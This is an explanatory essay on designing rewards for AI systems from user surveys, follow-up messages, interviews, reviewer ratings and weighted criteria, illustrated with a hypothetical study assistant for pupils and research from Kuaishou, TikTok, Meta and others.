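| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |

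Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. When the researchers added its predicted answers to the ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36%.

The interest question may still be useful in ranking. Meta reports that ranking videos by predicted answers to this question improved engagement and retention in tests with over 10 million users. Better choices across hundreds of videos can affect whether a person returns the next day, even though their rating of a single video may barely predict it.

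Returning is also the company's goal, not necessarily the user's. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's deliberate self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. But it shows only that the net benefit is above zero, since users with a net benefit of 1 and of 10 both come back.

### Fewer than 100 answers per million views

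*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a newer system from Kuaishou's researchers. The app shows users the question "Are you satisfied with this video?", which they can answer with satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears only after the user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses people who swipe away at once, whereas Meta's question about returning does not.

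The app shows the questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of the questionnaires they see. A million views therefore yield about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers. The same million views produce watch times, likes and skips for every video. If one network learns from the survey answers and the behaviour data together, the behaviour data almost completely determines its updates.

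EASQ keeps the two kinds of data apart during training. A large shared network turns information about the user and the video into an internal representation, h. A LoRA module, which is a pair of small matrices added to a larger network, produces a correction, a. The system then has two paths:

- ranking path: h + stop(a)
- satisfaction path: stop(h) + a

Here "stop" lets a value through but blocks training updates from flowing back. Behaviour data therefore updates the shared network but not the correction, and survey answers do the reverse. Each path also has its own set of small specialist networks.

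The ranking path can use the correction, but it still needs a push to follow the survey answers. The researchers provide one with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on preferences without a separate reward model. For a video A that got a "satisfied" answer and a video B that got a "dissatisfied" one, the loss is

−ln σ(0.1 × [ln(m_A / m_B) − ln(s_A / s_B)])

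where m is the main ranking's score, s is the satisfaction path's score, and σ is the function that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is larger when the main ranking favours A by less than the satisfaction path does. Training on it moves the main ranking towards the survey answers without touching the satisfaction path. Only the main ranking chooses videos in the live app.

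The weight of this loss has to be moderate, because in offline tests increasing it improved the ranking up to a point and then made it worse. Removing the LoRA module hurt the results more than removing any other part.

Li and colleagues compared EASQ with the existing system for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic, in two settings within the app.

| Measure | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
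| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Shares with other people | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The effects are small, which is normal for a mature product. If 20 in every 100 answers were "dissatisfied" before, a relative fall of 1.129% leaves about 19.8. Satisfaction rose together with watch time, which is encouraging because content that people find hard to stop watching should raise watch time but lower satisfaction. But the satisfaction figures come from the same question that the system was trained on, so they can't show whether the question measures what users want.

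The researchers also checked the question against behaviour. Users watched and interacted more than usual with videos they called satisfying, and less with videos they called dissatisfying, which the researchers take as evidence of validity. But they used questionnaires because behaviour is a noisy and biased guide to satisfaction, so this agreement doesn't settle whether the question is valid. The informative cases are the ones where answers and behaviour disagree, and someone would have to interview those users to find out which to believe.

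Seven days may also be too short. Cunningham and colleagues describe a YouTube change that ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had passed the comparison group's. At Facebook, users whose ranking had fewer quality terms were more active after one month but less active after two years.

*DrEM* (2026) builds on EASQ, which it treats as an established production system, and reports a further 0.124% rise in time spent in the app from handling noisy predictions better. Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026), also at Kuaishou, improved on EASQ in *Uncertainty as Remedy* without collecting more survey answers. In training, their model gives more weight to videos where behaviour signals conflict, such as one a user would probably watch to the end but not like. They report that the resulting rankings agree better with questionnaire answers. Behaviour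 data may therefore already contain some of what surveys reveal, although the researchers needed questionnaires to find that out.

### Who chooses to answer

With a response rate under 2%, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Yu and colleagues correct for this at TikTok with a second model that predicts whether a user will answer a survey. They weight each answer by the inverse of the predicted probability that the user would respond. The number of surveys the user has submitted before is one of the model's most important inputs.

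Suppose the invented study assistant asks 1,000 pupils whether they are satisfied with an answer. Half are keen on surveys and respond 20% of the time, and 80% of these keen pupils are satisfied. The other half are reluctant and respond 4% of the time, and 40% of them are satisfied. The team receives 100 answers from keen pupils, 80 of them positive, and 20 from reluctant pupils, 8 of them positive. The raw satisfaction rate is 88/120, or 73%. The correction counts each answer from a keen pupil 1/0.2 = 5 times and each one from a reluctant pupil 1/0.04 = 25 times. This gives (400 + 200)/1,000 = 60%, the true rate among all 1,000 pupils.

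The correction makes the result depend heavily on a few people. Here, eight reluctant pupils account for a third of the satisfied total, and one accidental tap counts as 25 pupils. Zhang and colleagues at Kuaishou limit this by setting a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.1, each reluctant answer counts ten times, and the estimate is 480/700, or 69%, which is more stable but still too high.

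At TikTok, the correction improved predictions for all three surveys that the researchers tested. For the satisfaction survey, the AUC (the ranking measure that Konya and colleagues also used) rose from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of users least likely to respond, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. In live tests, the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53%.

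These figures come from people who answered. The method assumes that, among users with the same predicted response rate, those who answer resemble those who don't. If pupils answer mainly when they are annoyed, and nothing in their history reveals this, the weights won't remove the bias. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some users answer at random, and leave that problem to future work.

### What a one-line question leaves out

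Li and colleagues chose their question to capture the user's immediate experience of one video, which they distinguish from long-term interests and values. The equivalent question for the study assistant would be "Are you satisfied with this answer?"

This question avoids several problems with the team's criterion about the last step. Nobody has to define a step, and the question works for essays as well as algebra. It also handles the exception well, because a pupil whose homework is due tonight answers with that in mind. The predictor still needs the deadline as an input, or it will average the two situations as a reward model would.

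However, the scores don't record the pupils' reasons. If one pupil is dissatisfied because the explanation was too long and another because the assistant gave away the result, both answers become the same zero. With enough data, a model could learn which features of an answer go with dissatisfaction, but the interviews had already established this. TikTok keeps some of this detail. If a user marks a video as inappropriate, a second page asks why, with options such as violent, hateful or spammy, and the model predicts each reason separately. The team could likewise offer "too long", "wrong" and "did too much for me", but it would have few examples of each, and pupils could choose only from the reasons the team had thought of.

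A question asked right after the conversation also misses harm that appears later. A pupil who receives a confident but wrong solution may be satisfied until the teacher returns the homework. The team could ask again then, but fewer pupils would answer and some would have forgotten the conversation.

The method also depends on scale. If the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and the team copies Kuaishou's rates, the team will receive at most one survey response a day. If it instead surveyed pupils after 5% of answers and 20% of them responded, it would receive 100 responses a day, but it would interrupt pupils ten times as often. A small predictor needs less data than a large one, which is one reason to train a light model on top of existing predictions, as Meta did. For the study assistant, the inputs could be the grader's verdicts on each criterion.

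The team can also use the survey to test its findings from the interviews. It could ask some pupils both whether they were satisfied and whether the assistant had left the last step to them. If the findings are right, the two answers should usually agree when no deadline is near. Pupils who say they got to do the last step themselves but were still dissatisfied would be good to interview next.

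## Learning the reward from dialogue and from users' reactions

Rubrics and surveys require a team to decide beforehand what matters, by listing criteria or choosing a question. A team can instead train on what people say in their own words, by having a model interview them about examples, reading the messages they send after an answer, or paying reviewers to judge real conversations. User researchers still shape the result in each case, though their role is easier to overlook.

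### A model that interviews one person

Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) builds a reward model for a single person out of roughly a quarter of an hour of conversation. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested it on simulated agents, not chatbots. In their first test, a blue agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid of four orchards, each with its own owner, and picks apples. The participant has to convey what it would mean for this agent to be respectful. The process has five steps:

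1. The system sorts a large pool of recorded behaviour into clusters and shows the person the most typical example from each, so that the examples vary.
2. The person writes one to three sentences on whether the agent was respectful in each example, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others.
4. The person responds to the guess, and can go back and explain the first examples again.
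5. The language model judges some new examples, and the system asks the person about the one where the model is least certain.

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives an example of the third step. The model outputs a guess that the person wants the agent to stay in its own orchard, then a question about whether it also matters if the agent picks up garbage or steals apples.

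In the fifth step, the system calculates uncertainty as 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities the model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, and 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1, so the system asks about the first case. Afterwards, the language model is the reward function. Given the whole conversation and a description of a new behaviour, it returns 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise.

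Blair and colleagues recruited 21 people at the University of Waterloo for the study of respect and nine for a second study, in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and each choice harms different people or animals. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked the reward model's predictions against those labels. They also compared the model with a version that saw examples and explanations but had no reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on up to 30 of each participant's labels. The figures for the first study are balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%.

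| Reward model | Respectful agent (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Same approach without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| One small network per person | 59% | 79% |
| One small network for everybody | 48% | 77% |
| One image network per person | not tested | 67% |
| One image network for everybody | not tested | 77% |

In the study of respect, where people meant different things by the word, individual models clearly outperformed the shared one. One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each used seven features. Only two participants used the same set. Agreement on the labels was low (a multi-rater kappa of 0.336), and the shared network did no better than guessing, although it had 21 times as much data. Random mistakes by participants could explain the low agreement, but not why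 the individual networks did better than the shared one.

The participants in the car study agreed with each other more (0.460). Eight of the nine wanted to minimise casualties, and eight considered traffic rules. Blair and colleagues write that shared models did better in this study, but their figures support this only for the networks that had to learn from images, a harder task for which pooled data helps. The other two networks scored 79% and 77%, a difference too small to be meaningful with nine participants.

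The researchers describe IRDA as sample-efficient because it needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. It looks less efficient in terms of participants' time. In the car study, the dialogue took 18.5 minutes on average and labelling 50 scenarios took about 12, so 30 labels would have taken about seven minutes and produced a much more accurate model than the dialogue did. The small networks' task was easier because they received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers. Homework answers don't come with such a list, although a rubric grader's verdicts could supply one. With that list, 30 quick ratings from a pupil might be more useful than a long conversation.

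An accuracy of 68% is also low for a reward that a system will be trained to maximize. The language models were old (GPT-3.5 according to the 2025 paper, GPT-4 Turbo for the guesses according to the 2024 version), and a current model would probably do better. The researchers didn't train an agent on the resulting rewards, but they warn that querying a language model throughout training may cost too much, and IRDA's grader has to process the entire interview for every output.

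User researchers become involved at the third step, because the instructions for guessing and suggesting features are in effect an interview guide. Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the suggestions. The dialogue may have helped them reflect, as intended, since people often form preferences while they answer. But an interviewer who keeps mentioning a feature, such as garbage, also makes people more likely to say they care about it. The changes also complicate the comparison with the version without dialogue, because participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue and that version had to predict judgements the dialogue may already have changed.

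For the hypothetical study assistant, a researcher would have to decide whether the model may bring up deadlines and the last step, and if so, whether before or after pupils have given their own reasons. Leaving deadlines out would be risky if none of the examples included one. It is probably safer to let the pupil finish, then suggest features from the earlier interviews and record which ones the pupil had raised unprompted. Accuracy figures can't settle whether each pupil should then get an assistant trained to their own taste, because that is a question of policy.

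### Follow-up messages as ratings

Most users will never be interviewed, but many send another message, which can show what they thought of the assistant's previous answer. A pupil who writes "You calculated that wrong" has in effect rated that answer without being asked. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model entirely on such reactions, taken from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

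They first had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. For the full dataset, the same model sorted messages into five levels:

| Level | Example of a follow-up message | Score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
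| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." | left out |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The researchers then counted a neutral message as positive if it was close in topic to a positive one within two turns, which added about 12,310 examples. They also used the model to find users who complained because the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request, and corrected 572 of those labels. This left about 186,000 labelled answers.

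The reward model, WildReward, learns three probabilities for each answer: that the user's reaction will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

For example, an answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 gets a score of 2.6. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores have a fixed scale, so a team could use the same threshold to identify unacceptable answers to any question.

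Results were mixed on standard tests, in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, chose correctly 69.7% of the time on a set where style misleads the judge, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a general test, it scored 86.0%, and seven of the eight scored higher. Its lead on the harder set may come from its newer base model (Qwen3) as well as from the users' reactions.

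Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, WildReward scored them, and training moved the model towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using a conventional reward model. The largest gains were on two tests of open-ended answers, both judged by GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that users' reactions contain a usable signal, though no users compared the trained model with the original.

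Reward models also did better when the same number of labels came from ten times as many users. A team should therefore prefer, if it can choose, a few reactions from each of many pupils to many reactions from a few enthusiastic ones.

### What silence and politeness hide

The 82% of messages that express no view are mostly new requests. When a pupil moves on to question 4, her message looks the same whether she got what she needed on question 3 or gave up on it. The last answer in a conversation gets no label, because no message follows it, even if the pupil left because she had lost trust.

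People who do react complain far more often than they praise. In the first sample, about one in 18 messages that expressed a view were positive. Yet the researchers report that around 55,000 of the 186,000 labels in the final dataset are positive, or about 30%. Much of that increase probably comes from inferring approval from less explicit messages. When a message is unclear, the instructions allow the labelling model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge the answer's quality and record a high-quality answer as positive and a poor one as a rejection. Some labels may therefore reflect the model's assessment of the answer rather than the user's reaction.

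Small decisions about labels can have large effects. With the 572 corrected complaints, about 0.3% of the data, the smaller WildReward model preferred a proper refusal of a harmful request 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. The correction also made the model worse on harmless requests, an effect that the paper gives less attention. The model preferred the helpful answer to these requests 72.0% of the time with the correction, compared with 97.0% without it.

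Politeness is harder to correct for. "Thanks, this solves it" earns the top score, and a pupil would naturally write it after the invented assistant gives a full solution. If the assistant stops at 3x = 15 and the pupil writes "So x = 5?", the pupil has done what most of the interviewed pupils wanted, but the message would count as neutral because it has no emotional cue. "Can't you just tell me?" would count as a complaint. A reward model trained on these reactions would learn to reward giving away the last step. As with survey answers, a pupil may also say thanks before discovering a mistake.

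User researchers should define the levels to fit the product. They could add a level for messages in which the pupil takes over the work, and have the labelling model check for a deadline before it treats thanks as success. To test the definitions, a researcher could go through old conversations with twenty pupils and ask how satisfied they were at each point. Peng and colleagues checked samples of labels by reading them, which can show whether a label fits the message but not what the user thought.

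To test whether scores were comparable across prompts, the researchers built a set of 948 answers with positive or negative reactions. Two of them read the negative ones and removed those that reflected a personal preference instead of an objectively poor answer. This is reasonable for measuring general quality, but it would remove the cases that user research is meant to find. For example, "I wanted to do that bit myself" is a personal preference that a team building the study assistant would want to keep.

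### Reviewers who read real conversations

A company can also pay people to read users' actual conversations and judge answers on the users' behalf. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) describes such a programme at OpenAI, based on leaked instruction guides, internal messages and real prompts. Hundreds of contractors work on it. Each reviewer reads a user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several ChatGPT replies.

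According to one guide, an excellent reply shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Reviewers also check for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) recounts from Cox's reporting. The rules allow ChatGPT to say that it found some information, but not to begin a reply with "as a chef, I like to", because that implies it has a human life.

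Reviewers can fill some of the gaps left by follow-up messages, because they can rate an answer the user never responded to and compare it with replies the user never saw. But the second stage relies on a reviewer's guess at what the user wanted. Given only "3x + 5 = 20", a sensible reviewer would write that the user wants to know x, and would then mark down a reply that stops at 3x = 15, even if the user wanted to finish the problem alone. Interview findings could prevent this only through the reviewers' instructions. A researcher might add that a pupil who mentions no deadline usually wants to finish alone, include two or three rated examples, and then check whether pupils agree with the reviewers' summaries of what they wanted.

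Such instructions are hard to keep consistent. According to Tech Times UK, one reviewer told Cox that the rules keep changing and often conflict. The outlet also reports that reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, even though the guide mentions accurate help. This suggests that other teams check facts. If a study assistant learned only from these ratings, a smooth answer with a subtle error could score well.

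A team can't be sure that the judgements are human either. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The reported pay of more than $50 an hour makes the temptation easy to understand. Mixing in a few prompts with known ratings would catch careless reviewing, but probably not contractors who use a good model.

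The privacy problem is serious because people tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't tell a researcher. Some prompts Cox saw included requests to keep the content secret. Reviewers don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past questions, including where the user may live. OpenAI told Cox that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information before review, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Reviewers are supposed to escalate any sensitive details they read.

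Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI didn't answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. OpenAI writes on one of its help pages that authorised staff and outside service providers may access content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. It excludes temporary chats from model improvement, and it excludes business and education workspaces by default. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review, which Constantin describes as limited to users who have opted in.

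Constantin argues that removing names doesn't settle the legal question in Europe. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. In the United States, two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

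A reviewer who knows the pupil's age, recent test results and deadline can judge the study assistant's reply much better than one who sees only the equation. But sharing those details intrudes on the pupil's privacy. A small panel of pupils who agree, with their parents, to share conversations for a month would avoid most of this problem. The panel would be less representative than a random sample of users, but the researchers could ask its members what they meant.

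### Choosing between the three forms of reward

The invented team has findings but few users, so it would naturally start with rubrics. It could check the rubrics with a short survey and read follow-up messages for complaints that no criterion covers. If 10,000 answers a day received follow-ups and pupils reacted at WildChat's rates, about 1,800 of those messages would contain feedback, compared with perhaps 100 survey responses a day. In the table, legibility means how easily someone can see why an answer received its score.

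| | Graded rules | Predicted surveys | Learned reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Criteria, preferably for each prompt, and a sample of verdicts checked by people | Thousands of answers to one question, or more for a large predictor | Four to six discussed examples per person for IRDA; about 186,000 labelled reactions for WildReward |
| Cost | Grading is cheap, but writing and checking good criteria takes expert time | Each answer is cheap, but every question interrupts a user | Follow-up messages arrive free and a model can label them; interviews take users' time, and reviewers are expensive |
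| Legibility | High, with a verdict for each criterion, unless the grader gives one overall rating | Moderate, because the question is clear but the reasons for an answer aren't | Low for a trained reward model; better for IRDA, which leaves a transcript, and for reviewers' written critiques |
| What is lost | Anything nobody thought to write down | Reasons, people who don't respond, and effects that appear later | Silent users, harm that people notice later, and the difference between being pleased and being helped |
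| When it suits | The team has specific findings and can say what a good answer contains | The product has many users and quality is a matter of immediate experience | People can recognise what they want but not define it, or the product already has many conversations it may lawfully use |

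## Setting the weights between criteria

The hypothetical team drew three criteria from its interviews for answers given when no deadline is near. An answer should leave the last step to the pupil, be short, and be open about doubt. The third criterion comes from the finding that one confident error destroys trust. To add up the verdicts on these criteria, the team needs a weight for each, but the twenty interview transcripts don't provide any.

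Suppose answer A meets only the first criterion, and answer B meets only the other two. The table compares the team's chosen weights with weights based on how often pupils mentioned each subject.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Chosen weight | Mentions | Weight from mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the last step to the pupil | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.30 |
| Short | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 14 | 0.47 |
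| Open about doubt | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.23 |

A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4 with the chosen weights. The weights from mentions reverse this ranking, giving B 0.7 and A 0.3, so training would push the assistant toward B instead of A.

Weights affect which of two answers wins only when each answer meets a criterion that the other misses. Three yes-or-no criteria allow eight patterns of verdicts and 28 pairs of patterns. In 19 of those pairs, one answer meets every criterion the other meets and at least one more, so it wins under any positive weights. The two sets of weights give opposite rankings in three of the other nine pairs, and the chosen weights produce a tie in two more. If real answers rarely involve such trade-offs, the weights make little difference. This may be one reason the expert weights in Chain of Alignment barely improved on equal ones.

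### Why counting mentions is a poor substitute

Interviewers usually ask about one subject at a time, so pupils never have to say whether a long explanation is worse than an error. Their statements about importance also don't specify what range they apply to. "Length matters a lot" may be true of cutting 600 words to 60 but not of cutting 80 to 60. A weight measures the difference between meeting a criterion and missing it, but the team chose the criterion "at most 60 words" only after the interviews.

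Some researchers treat frequency as a sign of importance, as in the interview study *In the Information Age, do dementia caregivers get the information they need?* Others reject the idea. According to *Healthcare workers' attitudes to working during pandemic influenza*, the significance of a view in a focus group depends on how the group raises, discusses and negotiates it. *Public perceptions of Lyme disease and climate change in southern Manitoba, Canada* uses code counts to show which ideas occurred, but cautions that the counts don't necessarily reflect importance.

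Braun and Clarke's *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems* criticises a formula for sample sizes, but one of its objections also applies to weights. If researchers choose participants deliberately and ask them all about a subject, nearly everyone will have some view on it, so its prevalence means little. The fourteen mentions of length might only show that the interviewer asked about length twice. One talkative pupil could account for six of them. If the researcher had used separate codes for "too many words" and "too many steps", each might have had fewer than nine mentions. Pupils may also never say that answers should be correct, because they take it for granted. Counting pupils instead of mentions solves only the problem of the talkative pupil.

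The choice of prompts, rather than the weights, should reflect how often a situation arises. If the assistant has reason for doubt in one question out of ten, the criterion about doubt affects only a tenth of the prompts, whatever its weight. A team that also lowers the weight because pupils seldom mentioned doubt counts the rarity twice.

### Asking pupils to make the trade-off

If the values of the criteria add up, four questions are enough to rank all eight patterns. In each of the first three, the researcher shows pupils two answers that each meet a different single criterion and asks which they would rather have. Their choices rank the criteria. In the fourth, pupils choose between an answer that meets only the top criterion and one that meets only the other two, which here is the choice between A and B.

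Training also depends on the size of the differences in reward, which the team can estimate with the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the pupils compare pairs of answers that differ in only one criterion. Fifteen of the twenty prefer the answer that leaves the last step to them, twelve prefer the shorter answer, and twelve prefer the one that is open about doubt. The differences in reward are then ln(15/5) ≈ 1.10 for the first criterion and ln(12/8) ≈ 0.41 for each of the others. Dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, close to the chosen ones.

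The team can also check these figures against pupils' choices. The difference between A and B should be about 1.10 − 0.81 = 0.29, so about 57% of pupils should choose A. If only five of the twenty do, the values can't simply be added together. Perhaps a short answer seems curt on its own but honest when it admits doubt. The team would then need a separate term for meeting both criteria.

Twenty pupils are too few to determine the weight for brevity. If twelve of twenty prefer the shorter answer, the true share could be from about 39% to 78%, so the weight could be negative. With the same share among 400 survey responses, the difference in reward between the shorter and longer answers would be roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

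For rare but serious failures, a question about risk is more useful. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* explains how to test weights by finding the indifference point, the level of risk at which a gamble is as good as a safe option. For example, a self-driving car's reward might be 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. These rewards rank the outcomes sensibly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten and arrives on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. The indifference point is one crash in six trips, a risk hardly anyone would accept.

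Knox reports a basic failure of this kind in published rewards for self-driving cars. Of the nine that he and his colleagues could analyse, seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway to the destination than to staying parked. In his simplified illustration, the car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for the crash, for a total of 3.

The team could ask pupils a similar question. It would assign a value of 1 to a correct answer that leaves the last step to the pupil and 0 to a correct full solution. It would then ask how many confident errors per hundred answers pupils would tolerate from an assistant that otherwise leaves them the last step, before switching to one that always gives correct full solutions. If they would switch at five, the value x of an error satisfies 0.95 × 1 + 0.05x = 0, so x = −19. The interviews showed only that errors are worse than long explanations,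 which is compatible with −2 as well as −19.

This method assumes that people can judge small risks and care about the average result. Pupils would probably find it easier to judge twenty answers with one wrong than a "five per cent error rate".

### Expert judgement in an oral-health app

Users can't always foresee what a weight will do, and experts may be better placed to judge. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of a reward for Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth properly. Twice a day, its algorithm decides whether to send a message. The researchers expected a message to help or do nothing at the time, but thought too many could annoy people or become so familiar that later ones stopped working.

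They therefore subtracted a cost from brushing quality:

R = Q − C

Q is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C applies only when the app sends a message, and it has two parts:

- 100 if the person has brushed well over the past week (an average above 111) and received messages at more than about half of the opportunities.
- Another 100 if the person has received messages at more than about 80% of the opportunities, however well they brush.

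Suppose someone who usually brushes well has been getting messages 60% of the time. If the app sends another message and the person then brushes properly for 115 seconds, the reward is 15. It would have been 115 if the app had sent nothing and the person had brushed equally well.

Experts set the thresholds, and the researchers used simulations to help them choose a value of 100 for each of the two costs. They simulated 72 users for 70 days, varying how much responsiveness users lost after too many messages. Setting both costs to zero gave the worst brushing in every version of the simulation. But this result was partly built in, because the simulated users became less responsive under the same conditions that triggered the cost. The simulation used brushing records from 13 people who had received no messages, so the researchers also had to assume how people would respond to messages.

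Trella and colleagues didn't count annoyance as a harm in itself. They used the cost as a means to better brushing, so they could tune it by its effect on total brushing quality. The invented team could tune the weight on length in the same way if its only concern were that pupils stop reading long explanations and learn less. If the pupils' dislike matters for its own sake, there is no further outcome to tune the weight against, and somebody has to decide how much the dislike counts.

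A clinical trial of Oralytics ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, of whom 72 had usable data. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that the algorithm learned when messages help. For example, it learned to predict a benefit in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app the day before. In another situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance. The analysis doesn't include the trial's main health results. It also can't show whether the reward function's penalties were well chosen, because all participants had the same algorithm.

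### Adjusting weights by trial and error

Engineers often pick numbers, train a system, look at what it does and adjust the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with experience or training in the field, over half of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session.

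Participants trained a simulated agent on a small grid to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have given 1 point whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from that. Yet 97% added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent along the way, and 53% submitted values that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid.

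Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was and chosen numbers to match. One participant assigned a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is plausible, but because rewards accumulate over time, the agent's best strategy was to stay at the water and keep drinking, repeatedly collecting 0.3 while it went hungry.

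The study assistant could have the same issue if the team scores every turn of a conversation. Suppose a good hint earns 0.3 and finishing the problem earns 1. A conversation with two hints and a finished problem earns 1.6, but one with ten hints and no finished problem earns 3. Scoring the whole conversation once, when it ends, would avoid this.

Weights found by trial and error may also suit only one training set-up. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 sets of reward values by how well the agent performed with them. When they changed how heavily the algorithm discounted later rewards and ranked the sets again, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with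 a correlation of 0.07. These results come from one toy task, so the effect may be smaller for language models. Still, a team that changes its model or training method should check its weights again.

### Letting users set the numbers

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people without AI expertise can specify a reward. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot or self-driving car completing three simple tasks, such as moving a suitcase. They had to specify each behaviour both as a goal, by listing what should be true at the end, and as a reward, by giving points to actions in particular circumstances.

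The researchers expected goals to be easier than rewards, but only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. Participants often included conditions that were true only along the way, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which made the goal impossible to achieve. After the researchers changed the videos to show when a fact stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a third version, where another 15 people gave points for states instead of actions, both figures were 67%.

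In the first version, though, participants took an average of 149 seconds to specify a reward and 82 seconds to specify a goal, and 87% found goals easier to specify. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the samples were small and the tasks had no element of chance.

These participants only had to find numbers that reproduced a behaviour they had just seen, and many different numbers would have worked. It is harder to say how much one good is worth in terms of another. But the results suggest that pupils could help set weights if they could see the effects. A researcher could give them three sliders and a few pairs of answers, and let them move the sliders until the answer they prefer scores higher in each pair.

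### Fitting weights to overall ratings

Another way is to ask people only for an overall rating of each answer. The grader checks the criteria, and the team finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

rating ≈ c + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Each s is a verdict of 0 or 1, each w is a weight, and c is the expected rating of an answer that meets none of the criteria. This assumes that the criteria cover everything that affects the ratings, or at least that anything left out is unrelated to the criteria. If friendliness is left out and friendly answers tend to be short, the weight on brevity will include some of the effect of friendliness.

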